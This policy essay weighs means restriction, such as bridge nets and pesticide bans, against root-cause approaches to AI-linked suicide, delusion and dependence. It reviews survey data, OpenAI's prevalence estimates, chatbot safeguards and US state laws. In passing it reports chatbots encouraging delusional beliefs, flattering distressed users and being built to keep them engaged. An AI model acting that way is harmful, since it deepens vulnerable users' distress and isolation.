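# Means Restriction and Root Causes in Policy on AI-Linked Psychological Harm

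## The harm in question and two ways to prevent it

Suicide prevention takes two broad forms. A barrier on a bridge prevents deaths without treating anyone's depression, while a job, a friend or a therapist may keep a person from ever going to the bridge. The choice between them has come up again over AI chatbots, programs such as ChatGPT that converse in ordinary language. Families have sued chatbot companies over suicides and other mental health emergencies among users, as the fact-checking outlet PolitiFact has reported. Lawmakers can require changes to the chatbots, or leave them much as they are and address isolation, poverty, lack of mental health care or the companies' incentives.

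A safeguard is any protective feature of an AI product, such as a refusal, a crisis referral, a time limit or an age limit. Some safeguards resemble the barrier, and others are more like the friend. When a chatbot refuses to discuss methods of suicide, it acts like a barrier, putting an obstacle in the person's way without relieving the despair. A referral to a crisis line is closer to a sign on the bridge with a telephone number, since it blocks nothing and its value depends on who answers. A developer who trains a model to listen well and to steer a lonely user back towards other people is trying to do some of what the friend does. "Fix the product" and "fix the causes" therefore overlap more than the bridge example suggests.

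Readers in the United States who are thinking about suicide, or are worried about someone else, can call or text 988 to reach the Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. Readers elsewhere can call their local emergency number or a national crisis line.

### Kinds of harm

AI-linked psychological harm means suicide, self-harm, delusion, dependence or worsening distress where someone alleges, or evidence shows, that chatbot use contributed. The term leaves open what caused the harm, which is usually what the two sides dispute in the lawsuits. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, holds ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, responsible for harm to him. According to PolitiFact, OpenAI replied that he had shown risk factors long before he began using ChatGPT.

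The kinds of harm differ a good deal:

- Suicide and self-harm. Some people injure themselves with no wish to die, which clinicians call non-suicidal self-injury. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, treat this as distinct from suicidal behaviour, though the two often occur in the same person and self-injury goes with a higher risk of suicide.
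- Delusion. A person comes to hold, or holds more firmly, a belief with no footing in reality. Chatbots can feed such beliefs by answering grandiose, paranoid or imaginary ideas with encouragement, according to CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*.
- Dependence. A person leans on the chatbot so heavily that other relationships or obligations suffer. During outages of Character.AI, a service offering companion chatbots (chatbots for a continuing personal relationship), some members of an online user community described symptoms of withdrawal, as researchers at a UK government body noted in the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.
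- Worsening distress. Anxiety, anger or low mood deepens with use. OpenAI's own researchers have warned that ChatGPT's relationship advice can inflame emotions, according to an internal document that The New York Times reported on and that Faisal (2026), in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*, summarised.

Any comparison of the two approaches focuses most on suicide, because the evidence on restricting means concerns suicide. The bridge barrier has no counterpart for delusion or dependence, and it is not obvious what one would look like.

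### How many people turn to chatbots for support

About half of US adults use chatbots, and one in ten use them for emotional support, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. In the same survey, 20% of adults under 30 reported using them for emotional support, compared with 2% of those aged 65 and over (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). Using chatbots for companionship was rarer, at 7% even among the youngest adults.

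Young people aged 12 to 21 are increasingly turning to chatbots for emotional support. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a nationally representative survey of 1,009 people in this age group in November 2025. In it, 19.2% said they had asked a chatbot for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. Almost the same proportion, 19.8%, had received counselling from a professional. Those who had recently spoken with a physician about their mental health were more likely to use a chatbot this way, so for some of them the chatbot supplements professional care rather than replacing it. It may matter more for prevention that 63% of those who sought such advice from a chatbot had told nobody. Of all those who sought it, 92% called the advice somewhat or very helpful, but RAND treats this figure with caution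 because chatbots tend to flatter.

In an AI Security Institute survey of 2,028 people in Britain, more than one in three had used AI for emotional support or social interaction. That is far above the American figure, but "social interaction" includes a lot of casual chat. Nearly 10% use AI for emotional purposes weekly and 4% daily, according to eWeek's *33% of UK Citizens Now Use AI for Therapy* (2025).

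None of these surveys counted people in danger. The best-known numbers on that come from OpenAI, which can examine the conversations themselves. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) separately estimated the shares of weekly users who showed signs of suicidal planning or intent, psychosis or mania, and heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Psychosis disturbs a person's thinking, beliefs and perception, while mania is a state of high energy and grandiose ideas with little need for sleep. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, and the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* used that figure to convert the first two shares into head counts. The third head count below comes from the same multiplication.

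| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People, at 800 million weekly users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

OpenAI's two suicide figures use slightly different definitions. The figure for users covers only explicit signs of potential planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

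ChatGPT has grown since then. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users but gave no new shares. By November the number had reached 1.2 billion, according to a company manager quoted by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods and its users' behaviour changed, and that later measurements might not be comparable with earlier ones. Multiplying the 2025 share of users with signs of suicidal planning by the November 2026 audience therefore gives an unreliable figure of 1.8 million people a week.

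For teenagers, OpenAI has instead published figures on time spent. Teenagers use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day on average, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). A few could still be using it very heavily despite the low average, and dependence would show up among them.

### Why the shares do not count harms

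A share such as 0.15% measures what people typed, not how many came to harm or how often a chatbot caused it.

The estimates are uncertain partly because rare conversations are hard to detect accurately. OpenAI acknowledged that to find a useful fraction of these conversations it has to accept some false alarms, and compared the problem to testing for a rare disease. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 1,500 users in every million express suicidal intent in a given week, and that a detector catches 99% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 1,485 people correctly and 9,985 by mistake, so only about one flag in eight would be right. OpenAI published no error rate with its estimates, so outsiders cannot tell how far false alarms inflate them. A detector also misses some conversations, and some people in crisis never mention it. One user can show signs of both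 suicidal intent and emotional attachment, so adding the rows of the table would count some people twice.

Even perfect detection of suicidal thoughts would leave the larger problem of predicting who will die by suicide, because such thoughts are far more common than suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that three or four in a hundred people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years. Risk also rises and falls, sometimes within one conversation, and the strongest predictor of suicide is a person's past attempts and self-injury, which most AI systems have no access to.

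OpenAI's 0.15% figure also does not measure how the conversations affected people. Some may have left the chat calmer and called a friend, others may have left it worse, and for many it may have made no difference. Distress exists in every population, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many distressed users, whether or not it causes any distress. Measuring the chatbot's own contribution would require information on what happened to people afterwards and a comparison with similar people who did not use one.

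The shares can also miss harm that develops slowly. In *Mental health AI use may be popular but is it safe*, Hidenori Tanaka, a researcher at NTT Research, describes a lonely person who goes to a chatbot every night for reassurance. The chatbot is always available to listen, and the person gradually stops hearing from the family, friends and clinicians who might have disagreed. Every reply could pass a safety check but, as Tanaka argues, safe replies do not guarantee a safe relationship. Counts of alarming messages are therefore a poor way to find unsafe relationships.

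The numbers show that many people bring serious distress to chatbots, so even a small change in how chatbots respond could affect many of them, for better or worse.

### Means restriction and root causes

Means restriction makes a method of suicide harder to reach or less lethal for a whole population, without trying to change how people feel. Examples include bridge barriers and smaller packets of medicine. Saltz and Leibowicz list access to lethal means among the factors associated with a higher risk of acting on suicidal thoughts. If that risk rises and falls, an obstacle during a crisis may be enough to prevent a death. Researchers often report the results as an incidence rate ratio (IRR), the rate of events after a measure divided by the rate before it. An IRR of 0.25 means the rate fell by 75%.

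The standard worry about any such measure is displacement, where prevented harm reappears in another place, by another method or on another product. Method substitution is the form of displacement in which a person switches from one method of suicide to another. For chatbots, the equivalent would be a user switching to another service after the first one refuses a request.

Root causes are the conditions that produce distress or turn it into harm, and there are two kinds. One is social determinants, the living conditions that shape people's health, such as income, work, housing, relationships and access to care. Of these, access to care is the most directly relevant to chatbots. Saltz and Leibowicz cite a US estimate that more than one adult in five lives with a mental illness, and describe treatment as often expensive, stigmatised, uneven in quality or unavailable because there are too few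 providers. In their view, chatbots appeal to people the care system has not reached partly because a chatbot is available at any hour and seems to offer privacy without judgment.

Commercial determinants are the ways companies' products, marketing, lobbying and business models shape health. If a company earns more when people keep talking, it has a reason to build a chatbot that they find hard to leave. Tanaka locates the danger in such designs, which maximise retention or repeated engagement. Commercial determinants don't fit neatly into either approach. Limiting session length changes the product but not the company's motive, whereas making long sessions less profitable changes the motive, and the company then changes the product itself.

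### What "model-side" covers

People who favour changing the product often speak of "model-side measures". The phrase covers not only the AI model, the trained system that writes the replies, but also the features a company adds around it, and the difference between the two has practical consequences.

Training shapes the model's replies. OpenAI worked with clinicians to teach its model to recognise distress, calm a conversation and guide people towards professional care. Other safeguards operate outside the model. Classifiers, separate programs that sort text by its content, can block material, but they fail when they rate it as less serious than it is, as OpenAI conceded in *Helping people when they need it most*. OpenAI has also added reminders to take breaks, and it sends some sensitive conversations to a safer model. It places users whom its system estimates to be under 18 in a version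 with stronger protections and more parental controls, announced in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). To the model and product layers, Saltz and Leibowicz add a policy layer, which consists of the company's rules and procedures for matters such as escalating a case.

Not all of these layers are present in every product that uses a model. Many outside developers build their own products on a model through an interface called an API. Those products keep what the model learned in training, but they don't include a parental control that exists only in ChatGPT.

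### The positions

Some would start with the product, arguing that developers can change a chatbot for all its users at once, without waiting for society to improve. The Youth AI Safety Institute takes a strict version of this view for minors. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026) called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it can offer them a safe experience. Those who would start with social determinants answer that despair comes before the chatbot and will outlast any safeguard, so money should go to care, income and human contact. A third group would first change companies' incentives through liability, regulation and public investigation, such as the subpoena that several US states sent OpenAI, which the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). Others worry mainly about what restrictions take away, and Saltz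 and Leibowicz lend them some support by warning that cutting off a user in crisis may itself be a harm.

Few people hold only one of these views. Saltz and Leibowicz themselves call preventing harm and promoting well-being two sides of the same coin, and a government can pay for clinics while it regulates chatbots. But budgets and political attention are limited, so the disagreement is mostly about leverage, meaning how much harm each approach prevents for a given amount of money, time or political effort.

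## The case for restricting means

Advocates of means restriction argue that a small obstacle can have a large effect. Many suicidal crises are short, and people in crisis are usually ambivalent about dying. Many have a particular method or place in mind and do not readily switch to another. Methods also differ greatly in lethality, so someone who does switch may well survive. Most people who survive an attempt never die by suicide. If these claims are right, an obstacle that lasts through a short crisis can give a person decades of life.

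Researchers have fairly good evidence that deaths fall at a bridge once it has a barrier, but they know much less about what goes on in the mind of a person who turns back.

### How short the crises are

Most of what researchers know about the timing of decisions to attempt suicide comes from asking survivors. *Exploring the ambivalence model of suicidality among Iranian patients* reports interviews with 15 people who had attempted suicide, 12 of whom described a sudden decision. One thought that an hour or less had passed between deciding and setting out. In the survey reported in *Factors prompting and deterring suicides on the roads*, 44% of those who had attempted suicide on the roads called the attempt impulsive, opportunistic or unreflecting.

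The distress itself may have lasted much longer. Seven people also gave interviews for the roads study. Five described urges or spontaneous thoughts, yet three of the seven had lived with suicidal thoughts for many years. The argument holds even if the short peak comes during a long illness, since the obstacle only has to outlast the peak. This claim is narrower than "suicide is impulsive", which is how people often hear it.

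Survivors' accounts are imperfect evidence because people remember a crisis badly, and an attempt may look more sudden afterwards than it was. Hospital records also have gaps. Otsuka, Nakamura and colleagues (2015), in *The characteristics of the suicide attempter according to the onset time*, tried to establish when suicidal thoughts had begun in 2,818 people who came to emergency departments in Japan after an attempt, but could do so for only 2,274. Merli and Costanza (2024), in *Effectiveness of physical barriers to prevent suicide by jumping from high-risk bridges*, also point out that "impulsive" suicide still has no proper definition.

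Selection bias is a more serious problem, because researchers can interview only survivors. According to *Etiopathogenesis of Suicide*, people who die by suicide have planned for weeks, months or years, and impulsive attempts tend to be less lethal. If so, people who attempted impulsively are overrepresented among survivors, and interviews with survivors overstate how often a short delay would have been enough.

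A barrier can reduce deaths at a site even when an attempt there takes planning. Shin, Pirkis and colleagues (2024), in *Change in incidents of suicidal acts after intervention on a bridge*, studied a toll bridge in South Korea that people can reach only by vehicle, so an attempt there takes some preparation. After a barrier went up, deaths fell by about three quarters, from 3.3 a year to 0.9, and the rate at which staff had to stop people on the bridge fell by 63%. Shin and colleagues suggest that the barrier also deterred some people while they were still making plans, because the usual explanation, that barriers "buy time" for someone to step in or for the person to reconsider, would not account for fewer people arriving in crisis. The bridge company's records could not show whether those people went somewhere else.

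### Ambivalence and attachment to one method

Delay helps only people who might change their minds. In the Iranian interviews, participants were often still ambivalent when they decided to die, and one described the doubts as silenced rather than settled. Eleven of the 15 felt anxious, sad and stressed after deciding, and only two felt relief. Merli and Costanza cite people rescued at a bridge in San Francisco, who were grateful that the moment had passed. A large majority of them did not want to try again. Their gratitude doesn't prove that they were ambivalent before the rescue, but it is consistent with the Iranian accounts.

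The claim about preferred methods has less evidence behind it. Merli and Costanza report that some survivors at the same bridge would not have considered another place or method if that one had been closed to them. Shin, Pirkis and colleagues (2025) note in *Change in suicides during and after the installation of barriers* that, in 63 interviews with people who had said they would go to the Golden Gate Bridge, ease of access and the location itself were among the main reasons. People's accounts of what they would have done are a poor guide to what they do, so only studies of displacement can settle whether they would switch to another place or method.

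### What happens to survivors

The best-known evidence that people live on after a suicidal crisis comes from Richard Seiden of the University of California, Berkeley. In 1978 he reported on 515 people who were stopped from attempting suicide at the Golden Gate Bridge between 1937 and 1971. Of these, 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes, according to Branch in *Suicides were frequent at the Golden Gate Bridge. Not anymore*. The other 30 or so had died in other ways, including suicide.

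Advocates sometimes draw stronger conclusions from this study than it supports. An article on PsychiatryOnline puts the average follow-up at 26 years, but people who entered the study in 1971 had been followed for only about seven years when Seiden published. The 515 people studied were also not typical of everyone who went to the bridge. Others had more time to reach those who hesitated or were visibly distressed, while the most determined may have died. Seiden compared the group with 184 people treated in an emergency room after attempts elsewhere, but they were survivors too, so the comparison doesn't remove that problem. Everyone in the study had also met another person at the critical moment, and some may have gone on to treatment, whereas a person who turns back from a barrier may meet nobody.

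*Analysis of the cost effectiveness of a suicide barrier*, written before the Golden Gate Bridge had its net, assumed that 12–13% of survivors would later die by suicide. That is about twice the share of non-natural deaths in Seiden's study, but even at that rate, nearly nine in ten survivors would not die by suicide.

The same analysis shows how much depends on lethality. As Merli and Costanza describe it, the analysis assumed that everyone the barrier stopped would try again by another method. Because the alternatives are less lethal on average, about half would survive. At the bridge's usual rate of 30 deaths a year, some 600 people would die there over 20 years without the barrier, and the barrier would save about 286 of them. Restricting a method can therefore save lives even if many people switch to another, provided that the other is less deadly. By the same reasoning, restricting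 a method that rarely kills would achieve little, and it could increase deaths if people moved to a deadlier one.

### Barriers, and how to calculate their effect

Physical barriers have the most striking results. The fullest recent account is *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025), an umbrella review of 20 systematic reviews that together draw on 179 separate studies from 32 countries. In the strongest review of barriers, which pooled 12 studies, deaths at the sites fell by about 91%, with a 95% confidence interval of 73% to 97% (incidence rate ratio 0.09, 95% CI 0.03 to 0.27).

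The monthly rate of suicides at the Golden Gate Bridge fell by 73% after contractors installed a steel net below its walkways. They began the work in 2018 and finished in January 2024. Shin and colleagues counted 554 confirmed suicides in the 223 months before installation, or 2.48 a month, and eight in the first 12 months with the complete net, or 0.67 a month. The ratio of the two rates is 0.27, with a wide confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.54 because eight is a small number.

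To combine several sites, reviewers average the ratios from each site on a logarithmic scale, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The interval around 0.09 looks lopsided but is even on that scale, because 0.09 is three times 0.03 and one third of 0.27. Chance explained only about 12% of the variation between studies in the pooled analysis, so the average evidently hides large differences in how well barriers work from place to place. A separate pooling of 11 studies by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues health guidance in England, found a smaller effect, with a ratio of 0.24.

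The table repeats the single-site calculation for the net's second year, using the death count from Branch's report. It also includes 15 Swiss sites from *Comparing Different Suicide Prevention Measures at Bridges and Buildings* (Hemmer, Meier and Reisch, 2017). The Swiss ratios come from simple division, and the study's statistical models give slightly different values.

| Site and measure | Before | After | Rate ratio |
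|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge, net, 2024 | 554 deaths in 223 months | 8 deaths in 12 months | 0.27 |
| Golden Gate Bridge, net, 2025 | 554 deaths in 223 months | 4 deaths in 12 months | 0.13 |
| 15 Swiss sites, barriers and nets | 327 deaths in 2,679 months | 38 deaths in 1,101 months | 0.28 |
| Swiss sites with nets | 55 deaths in 656 months | 7 deaths in 364 months | 0.23 |

Before the Golden Gate Bridge had a safety net, an average of about 30 people a year died by suicide there. Nobody did between June and December 2025, though Branch reports one death early in 2026.

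The net may not account for the whole drop. Annual deaths at the bridge had peaked in 2013 and were already declining when work on the net began. Shin and colleagues could not adjust for the pandemic or for wider trends in suicide, and some suicides may have been recorded as accidental drownings. Still, a slow decline is unlikely to explain a drop from about 30 deaths a year to four.

It is less clear whether fewer people now go to the bridge in crisis. According to Branch, staff and others stopped 94 people there in 2025, about half the average before the nets. But Shin and colleagues report 8.22 such interventions a month between 2000 and mid-2018, or about 99 a year, only slightly more than in 2025. The 2025 figure is about half only when compared with the years after mid-2018, when interventions rose to 14.42 a month. More people in crisis may have come to the bridge in those years, or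 staff may have become better at noticing them.

A before-and-after comparison is more convincing when the measure is later reversed. Merli and Costanza describe such a case in Auckland, New Zealand. After a barrier was removed from an inner-city bridge, suicides there increased fivefold. The local council then installed a new, taller barrier, and suicides at the bridge fell to zero. A gradual change in the city's suicide rate could explain a single drop, but it is unlikely to explain both a rise after the barrier was removed and a fall after it was replaced.

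### Full and partial barriers

Barriers work better when they secure more of the site. Dwyer, Spittal and colleagues (2023) report in *Structural intervention at one bridge decreases the overall jumping suicide rate* that deaths at a bridge in the Australian state of Victoria fell by 69% while a barrier was being built and by 100% once it was complete. In a Norwegian survey that Merli and Costanza summarise, suicides fell from 11 to none across two bridges with full-length barriers, but deaths continued at a bridge with protection on only one section. The Swiss researchers also found full barriers more effective than partial ones. Steeg and colleagues report that full-height railway platform doors did better than half-height ones.

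Partial measures sometimes work. *Effectiveness of partial restriction of access to means in jumping suicide* (Shin, Pirkis and colleagues, 2024) compared four bridges in three countries, withholding their names to avoid encouraging imitation. Deaths fell by 63% at a South Korean bridge with a sensor-equipped fence and by 74% at a Canadian bridge with fencing at selected points. Two American bridges with more limited additions showed no significant change, but one had only 24 suicides in more than a decade, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit there. Shin and colleagues would use partial barriers as a stopgap until something more complete is ready, which seems reasonable given the mixed results.

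### Medicines, pesticides and firearms

Beyond bridges and railways, restrictions have to reach things that people keep at home, and the effects are generally smaller.

In 1998 the United Kingdom limited the size of paracetamol packs so that households would have less of the medicine at hand in a crisis. Five of the six studies that measured hospital admissions for self-poisoning found that they then fell, by between 11% and 31%. The evidence on deaths was mixed. The review that gathered these studies concluded that pack limits might not be enough alone, but Steeg and colleagues rate the review critically low in quality. Most of its studies followed events for only a year or two, and a later review did find evidence of fewer deaths. Paracetamol remains common in self-poisoning, and Steeg and colleagues think further restrictions are warranted.

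Two studies, one covering 23 countries, found no evidence that limits on prescribing a common class of antidepressants to people under 20 reduced suicides or hospital admissions for self-harm. Antidepressants are a treatment as well as a possible means of self-harm, so restricting them differs from restricting something people can easily do without.

The best evidence from poorer countries is on pesticides, because pesticide poisoning is a common method of suicide in many farming areas. A recent high-quality review found that, in its better studies, suicides by pesticide fell by 28% to 61% after governments banned highly hazardous products. Some of those studies allowed for trends that had begun before the ban, which most research on barriers does not. An earlier review of 23 studies in 15 countries found decreases in 19 of the studies and concluded that bans worked better than licensing.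 This fits the theory, because a licence limits who may buy a product, but the product can still be in the house or shed when someone reaches a crisis, whereas a ban eventually removes it. In another review, of measures that limited access without a ban, the only adequately sized study found no fall in pesticide self-poisoning.

Governments and gas suppliers restricted a means of suicide on a large scale when they made household gas less toxic, and householders did not have to change their behavior. Suicides by gas fell in every study for which reviewers could calculate the ratio of suicides after the change to suicides before it, though the ratios ranged from 0.03 to 0.82. Suicides by other methods rose in several of the countries, a problem that falls under displacement.

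Firearms fit this pattern less well, because they are highly lethal and the theory predicts a large benefit from restricting them, but the measured effects are small. Steeg and colleagues cite a 2025 review of 27 studies, 25 of them American, which linked restrictions to fewer suicide deaths but found small effects and serious weaknesses in method. An older review of 15 studies found the research too poor to support a conclusion. Among young people, firearm suicides fell in five of six studies and rose in the other. US states that required background checks or waiting periods for handguns had lower rates of firearm suicide than states that did not. A waiting period comes close to a direct test of whether delay saves lives, but that finding comes from one observational study, and NICE had very low certainty in it.

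Small measured effects could mean that the laws do little, or that researchers cannot detect their full effect. Steeg and colleagues suggest that data on gun ownership are inadequate. They also suggest that households in places where guns are widespread may own several, and a rule about new purchases does not affect the guns they already have.

### How good the evidence is

Nearly all of this research is observational. No one randomly assigns barriers to bridges, so researchers usually compare deaths at the same place before and after a change. Authorities also tend to act when deaths are unusually high, and such numbers often fall on their own. That could easily explain a 20% fall at one site, but not a 90% fall repeated at many sites in several countries.

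The number of reviews makes the evidence look broader than it is. Ten of the 20 reviews deal with jumping, but they draw on only 22 studies between them. Steeg and colleagues measured the overlap with the "corrected covered area", which is 0% if no study appears in more than one review and 100% if every review includes every study. The formula is (N − r) / (rc − r), where r is the number of distinct studies, c is the number of reviews and N is the total number of times that studies appear. The overlap for jumping was 35%, where anything above 15% counts as very high. That implies about 91 appearances, so the average study appeared in about four of the ten reviews. Agreement among these reviews is therefore far from ten independent confirmations. For medicines and firearms the overlap was only 4%.

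Steeg and colleagues rated 12 of the 20 reviews critically low in quality, but this may be less serious than it sounds, because the scale assesses how the reviews were conducted, not whether the restrictions were effective. A review gets the lowest grade if it has two critical weaknesses, and the most common two were the lack of a preregistered protocol and the lack of reasons for excluding particular studies. Several of the reviews date from before or soon after 2011, when the main register for protocols opened. However, a good grade doesn't mean the underlying studies are strong. The top-rated review of barriers, the source of the 0.09, rated its own evidence low in quality because the studies were observational. Steeg and colleagues did not reassess the 179 primary studies.

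The evidence also has large gaps. Apart from research on pesticides, almost all of it comes from high-income countries, and none of the research on barriers comes from low- and middle-income countries. Reviewers found no eligible studies of restrictions to prevent suicide on roads, and little on residential buildings. Few researchers have checked whether restrictions protect some groups better than others. In the reviews that looked for sex differences, only one study of barriers reported separate results for men and women, and it found fewer suicides among men but not among women.

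These weaknesses affect some conclusions more than others. Only an extraordinary amount of bias could explain away the results for full barriers, at least for deaths at the barrier itself. The case for pesticide bans is also strong, and in some respects better tested. For limits on paracetamol packs, the effect on hospital admissions is more certain than the effect on deaths. For firearm restrictions, the size of any benefit is unclear.

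### Measures that require nothing from the person at risk

Advocates favor means restriction partly for its large effects and partly because it works without any effort or cooperation from the person in danger. A helpline sign, by contrast, depends on a person in crisis noticing it, wanting help and making the call.

Joyner, Mackenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Suicide Prevention Measures at High-Risk Locations*, offer an explanation from the psychology of motivation. People who are strongly committed to one goal tend to suppress competing ones without being aware of it, which psychologists call goal shielding. This helps people concentrate in everyday life, but in someone who is attempting suicide it may suppress the impulse to seek help that a sign is supposed to encourage. A complete barrier doesn't depend on what the person is thinking. It may even change their thinking, since a goal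 that comes to look unattainable loses some of its appeal, and the wish for help may then return. The theory draws on research into other kinds of behaviour, and direct tests of it during suicidal crises are scarce.

Comparisons between measures also support restricting means. In a meta-analysis that Merli and Costanza summarise, barriers and nets cut deaths by more than 90%, while helpline signs and camera surveillance each roughly halved them. The South Korean toll bridge had a video detection system for almost three years before it had a barrier. During that time, staff stopped people at more than twice the previous rate, but deaths did not fall significantly until the barrier went up. The study covers only 35 deaths in total, so the cameras may have had some benefit that it did not detect.

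A barrier protects everyone, so it does not depend on predicting who will die by suicide, and putting one up takes no clinical skill. Paul Muller helped to found the Bridge Rail Foundation, which campaigned for a barrier at the Golden Gate Bridge from 2006. He told Branch that ordinary citizens can restrict means without "a lot of complex psychiatric training", and gave the example of locking up guns. Unlike a net, which protects people without their doing anything, a gun cabinet protects them only if the owner keeps locking it.

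Means restriction has bipartisan appeal. In September 2026, US senators Alex Padilla, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, introduced the Barriers to Suicide Act (Maxwell, 2026, *Golden Gate Bridge Suicide Net Inspires New Federal Barrier Bill*). The bill would give state and local governments grants for nets and barriers at bridges, buildings, car parks and railway stations. It would also fund research into which measures work best, including at the kinds of building for which Steeg and colleagues found little evidence.

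## The case for safeguards in AI products, and how well they work

State lawmakers, attorneys general, bereaved families and child safety groups want to start with the product, because a single change to a chatbot reaches all its users. Their case depends on safeguards working, but most available tests measure what chatbots say rather than what happens to the people who use them.

### Why start with the product

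A few companies control the chatbots that many people use. ChatGPT has nearly half of the American chatbot market, according to state complaints described in Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Saltz and Leibowicz argue that the developers of the leading general-purpose chatbots are best placed to set industry trends and make changes at scale. A government that wants safer chatbots can begin with a handful of companies, while reducing loneliness would require it to reach millions of people, many of whom have told nobody that they are struggling.

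Advocates also appeal to ordinary product safety. They argue that an AI company should have to show that its chatbot is safe for children, just as a manufacturer has to establish that a car seat is safe before selling it, instead of leaving families to show afterwards that it was dangerous. In the California State Senate press release *A Victory for Children*, Adam's parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, complained that companies had released companion chatbots to children "with vastly inadequate protections". The company can also examine conversations and test new versions, whereas a parent may not know that the conversations are taking place.

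Advocates need to show only that chatbots add to the danger for some users and that companies can reduce that danger at a reasonable cost. They do not need to show that a chatbot is the main cause of anyone's distress. The British government limited the size of paracetamol packs even though the drug's makers had not caused the despair of people who misused it.

Legal pressure has changed technology products before. In August 2026, Meta agreed to stronger child safety measures on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state. It then urged its competitors to adopt similar measures, and Fortune reports that OpenAI is making a similar appeal. A rule that binds every company keeps those with safeguards from losing users to competitors without them.

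But companies also try to influence the rules. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies have sought wording that would exempt some of their key products. Technology and business groups also opposed a New York bill to protect minors, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. So a company's support for a law is not good evidence that the law is strict.

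### How each safeguard works

Developers train the model to decline requests for information about suicide methods, and they may add a classifier that blocks a reply before the user sees it. Deciding what to withhold is hard because questions about suicide range from national statistics, which any student might need, to requests for technical detail. A chatbot that refuses every question about suicide also turns away people who are looking for help.

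Many other safeguards depend on detecting risk, which may build up over a long conversation. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health support. Slingshot AI, which makes Ash and employs four of the paper's six authors, trained the chatbot's conversational model to detect risk and offer crisis contacts. A separate classifier screens the user's messages but not the model's replies. A fast program flags anything that might concern suicide or self-injury, and a slower language model then checks each flag. If it confirms the risk, a banner with crisis contacts appears, and the system monitors Ash's replies more closely for up to five turns.

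Checking twice reduces false alarms. In the earlier hypothetical example, a detector screening a million users flagged 1,485 correctly and 9,985 by mistake. If a second check confirmed 95% of the correct flags and dismissed 90% of the mistaken ones, about 1,411 correct flags and 999 mistaken ones would remain. Nearly six in ten flags would then be right, up from one in eight, but the system would miss 74 more people who had expressed suicidal intent.

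*Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, Hanson's article for the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum, discusses pilot studies in which language models handled stated suicidal intentions well but were inconsistent with vague or passive suicidal thoughts. In one test, a model took a musing about death as a philosophical question and offered no crisis contacts. Better detection may require companies to infer and store sensitive facts about users' mental health, which some state privacy laws restrict.

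A crisis referral, like a helpline sign on a bridge, leaves the next step to the user. Saltz and Leibowicz consulted clinicians and people who had been suicidal, and found that some people avoid helplines because they fear being forced into a psychiatric hospital, while others don't know that helplines exist. One person they consulted asked whether chatbots could instead act as "gatekeepers". In suicide prevention, gatekeepers are members of the public who learn to ask about suicidal thoughts, persuade the person to accept help and then refer them to it. A chatbot that only displays a helpline number omits the first two steps.

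A handover goes further by bringing in another person, such as a crisis counsellor or a teenager's parent. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* reports that handovers can be difficult to arrange, partly because some users would rather keep talking to the AI. Unlike a helpline number, an alert to a parent does not depend on the teenager's cooperation, so in that respect it is closer to a barrier.

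Break reminders and time limits address heavy use more than moments of crisis. A reminder lets the user carry on, while a time limit stops the session. Limits on emotional or romantic role-play, such as training the chatbot not to act as a girlfriend or claim to have feelings, are meant to prevent attachment. Age limits determine who gets these protections, or who can use the product at all. They depend on "age assurance", which means any method of establishing or estimating a user's age.

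### What state laws require

Some US states now require many of these safeguards by law. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts 12 states with laws on companion chatbots at the start of September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

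| Requirement | States, as of September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tell users that they are talking to an AI | All 12 |
| Detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to crisis services | All 12 |
| Give minors extra protection, generally including limits on sexual content and manipulation | All except New York and Rhode Island |
| Escalate the response when signs of crisis are repeated or severe | Colorado, Georgia and Oregon |
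| Use commercially reasonable methods to estimate age | Colorado and, in narrower circumstances, Georgia |

State laws require different reminders. New York's first law requires one every three hours that the user is not talking to a human, according to the public radio station WSHU (2025). Fines under that law help pay for suicide prevention programmes, so a rule about products also funds some work on root causes. California's first law, SB 243, requires reminders for minors to take a break, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026).

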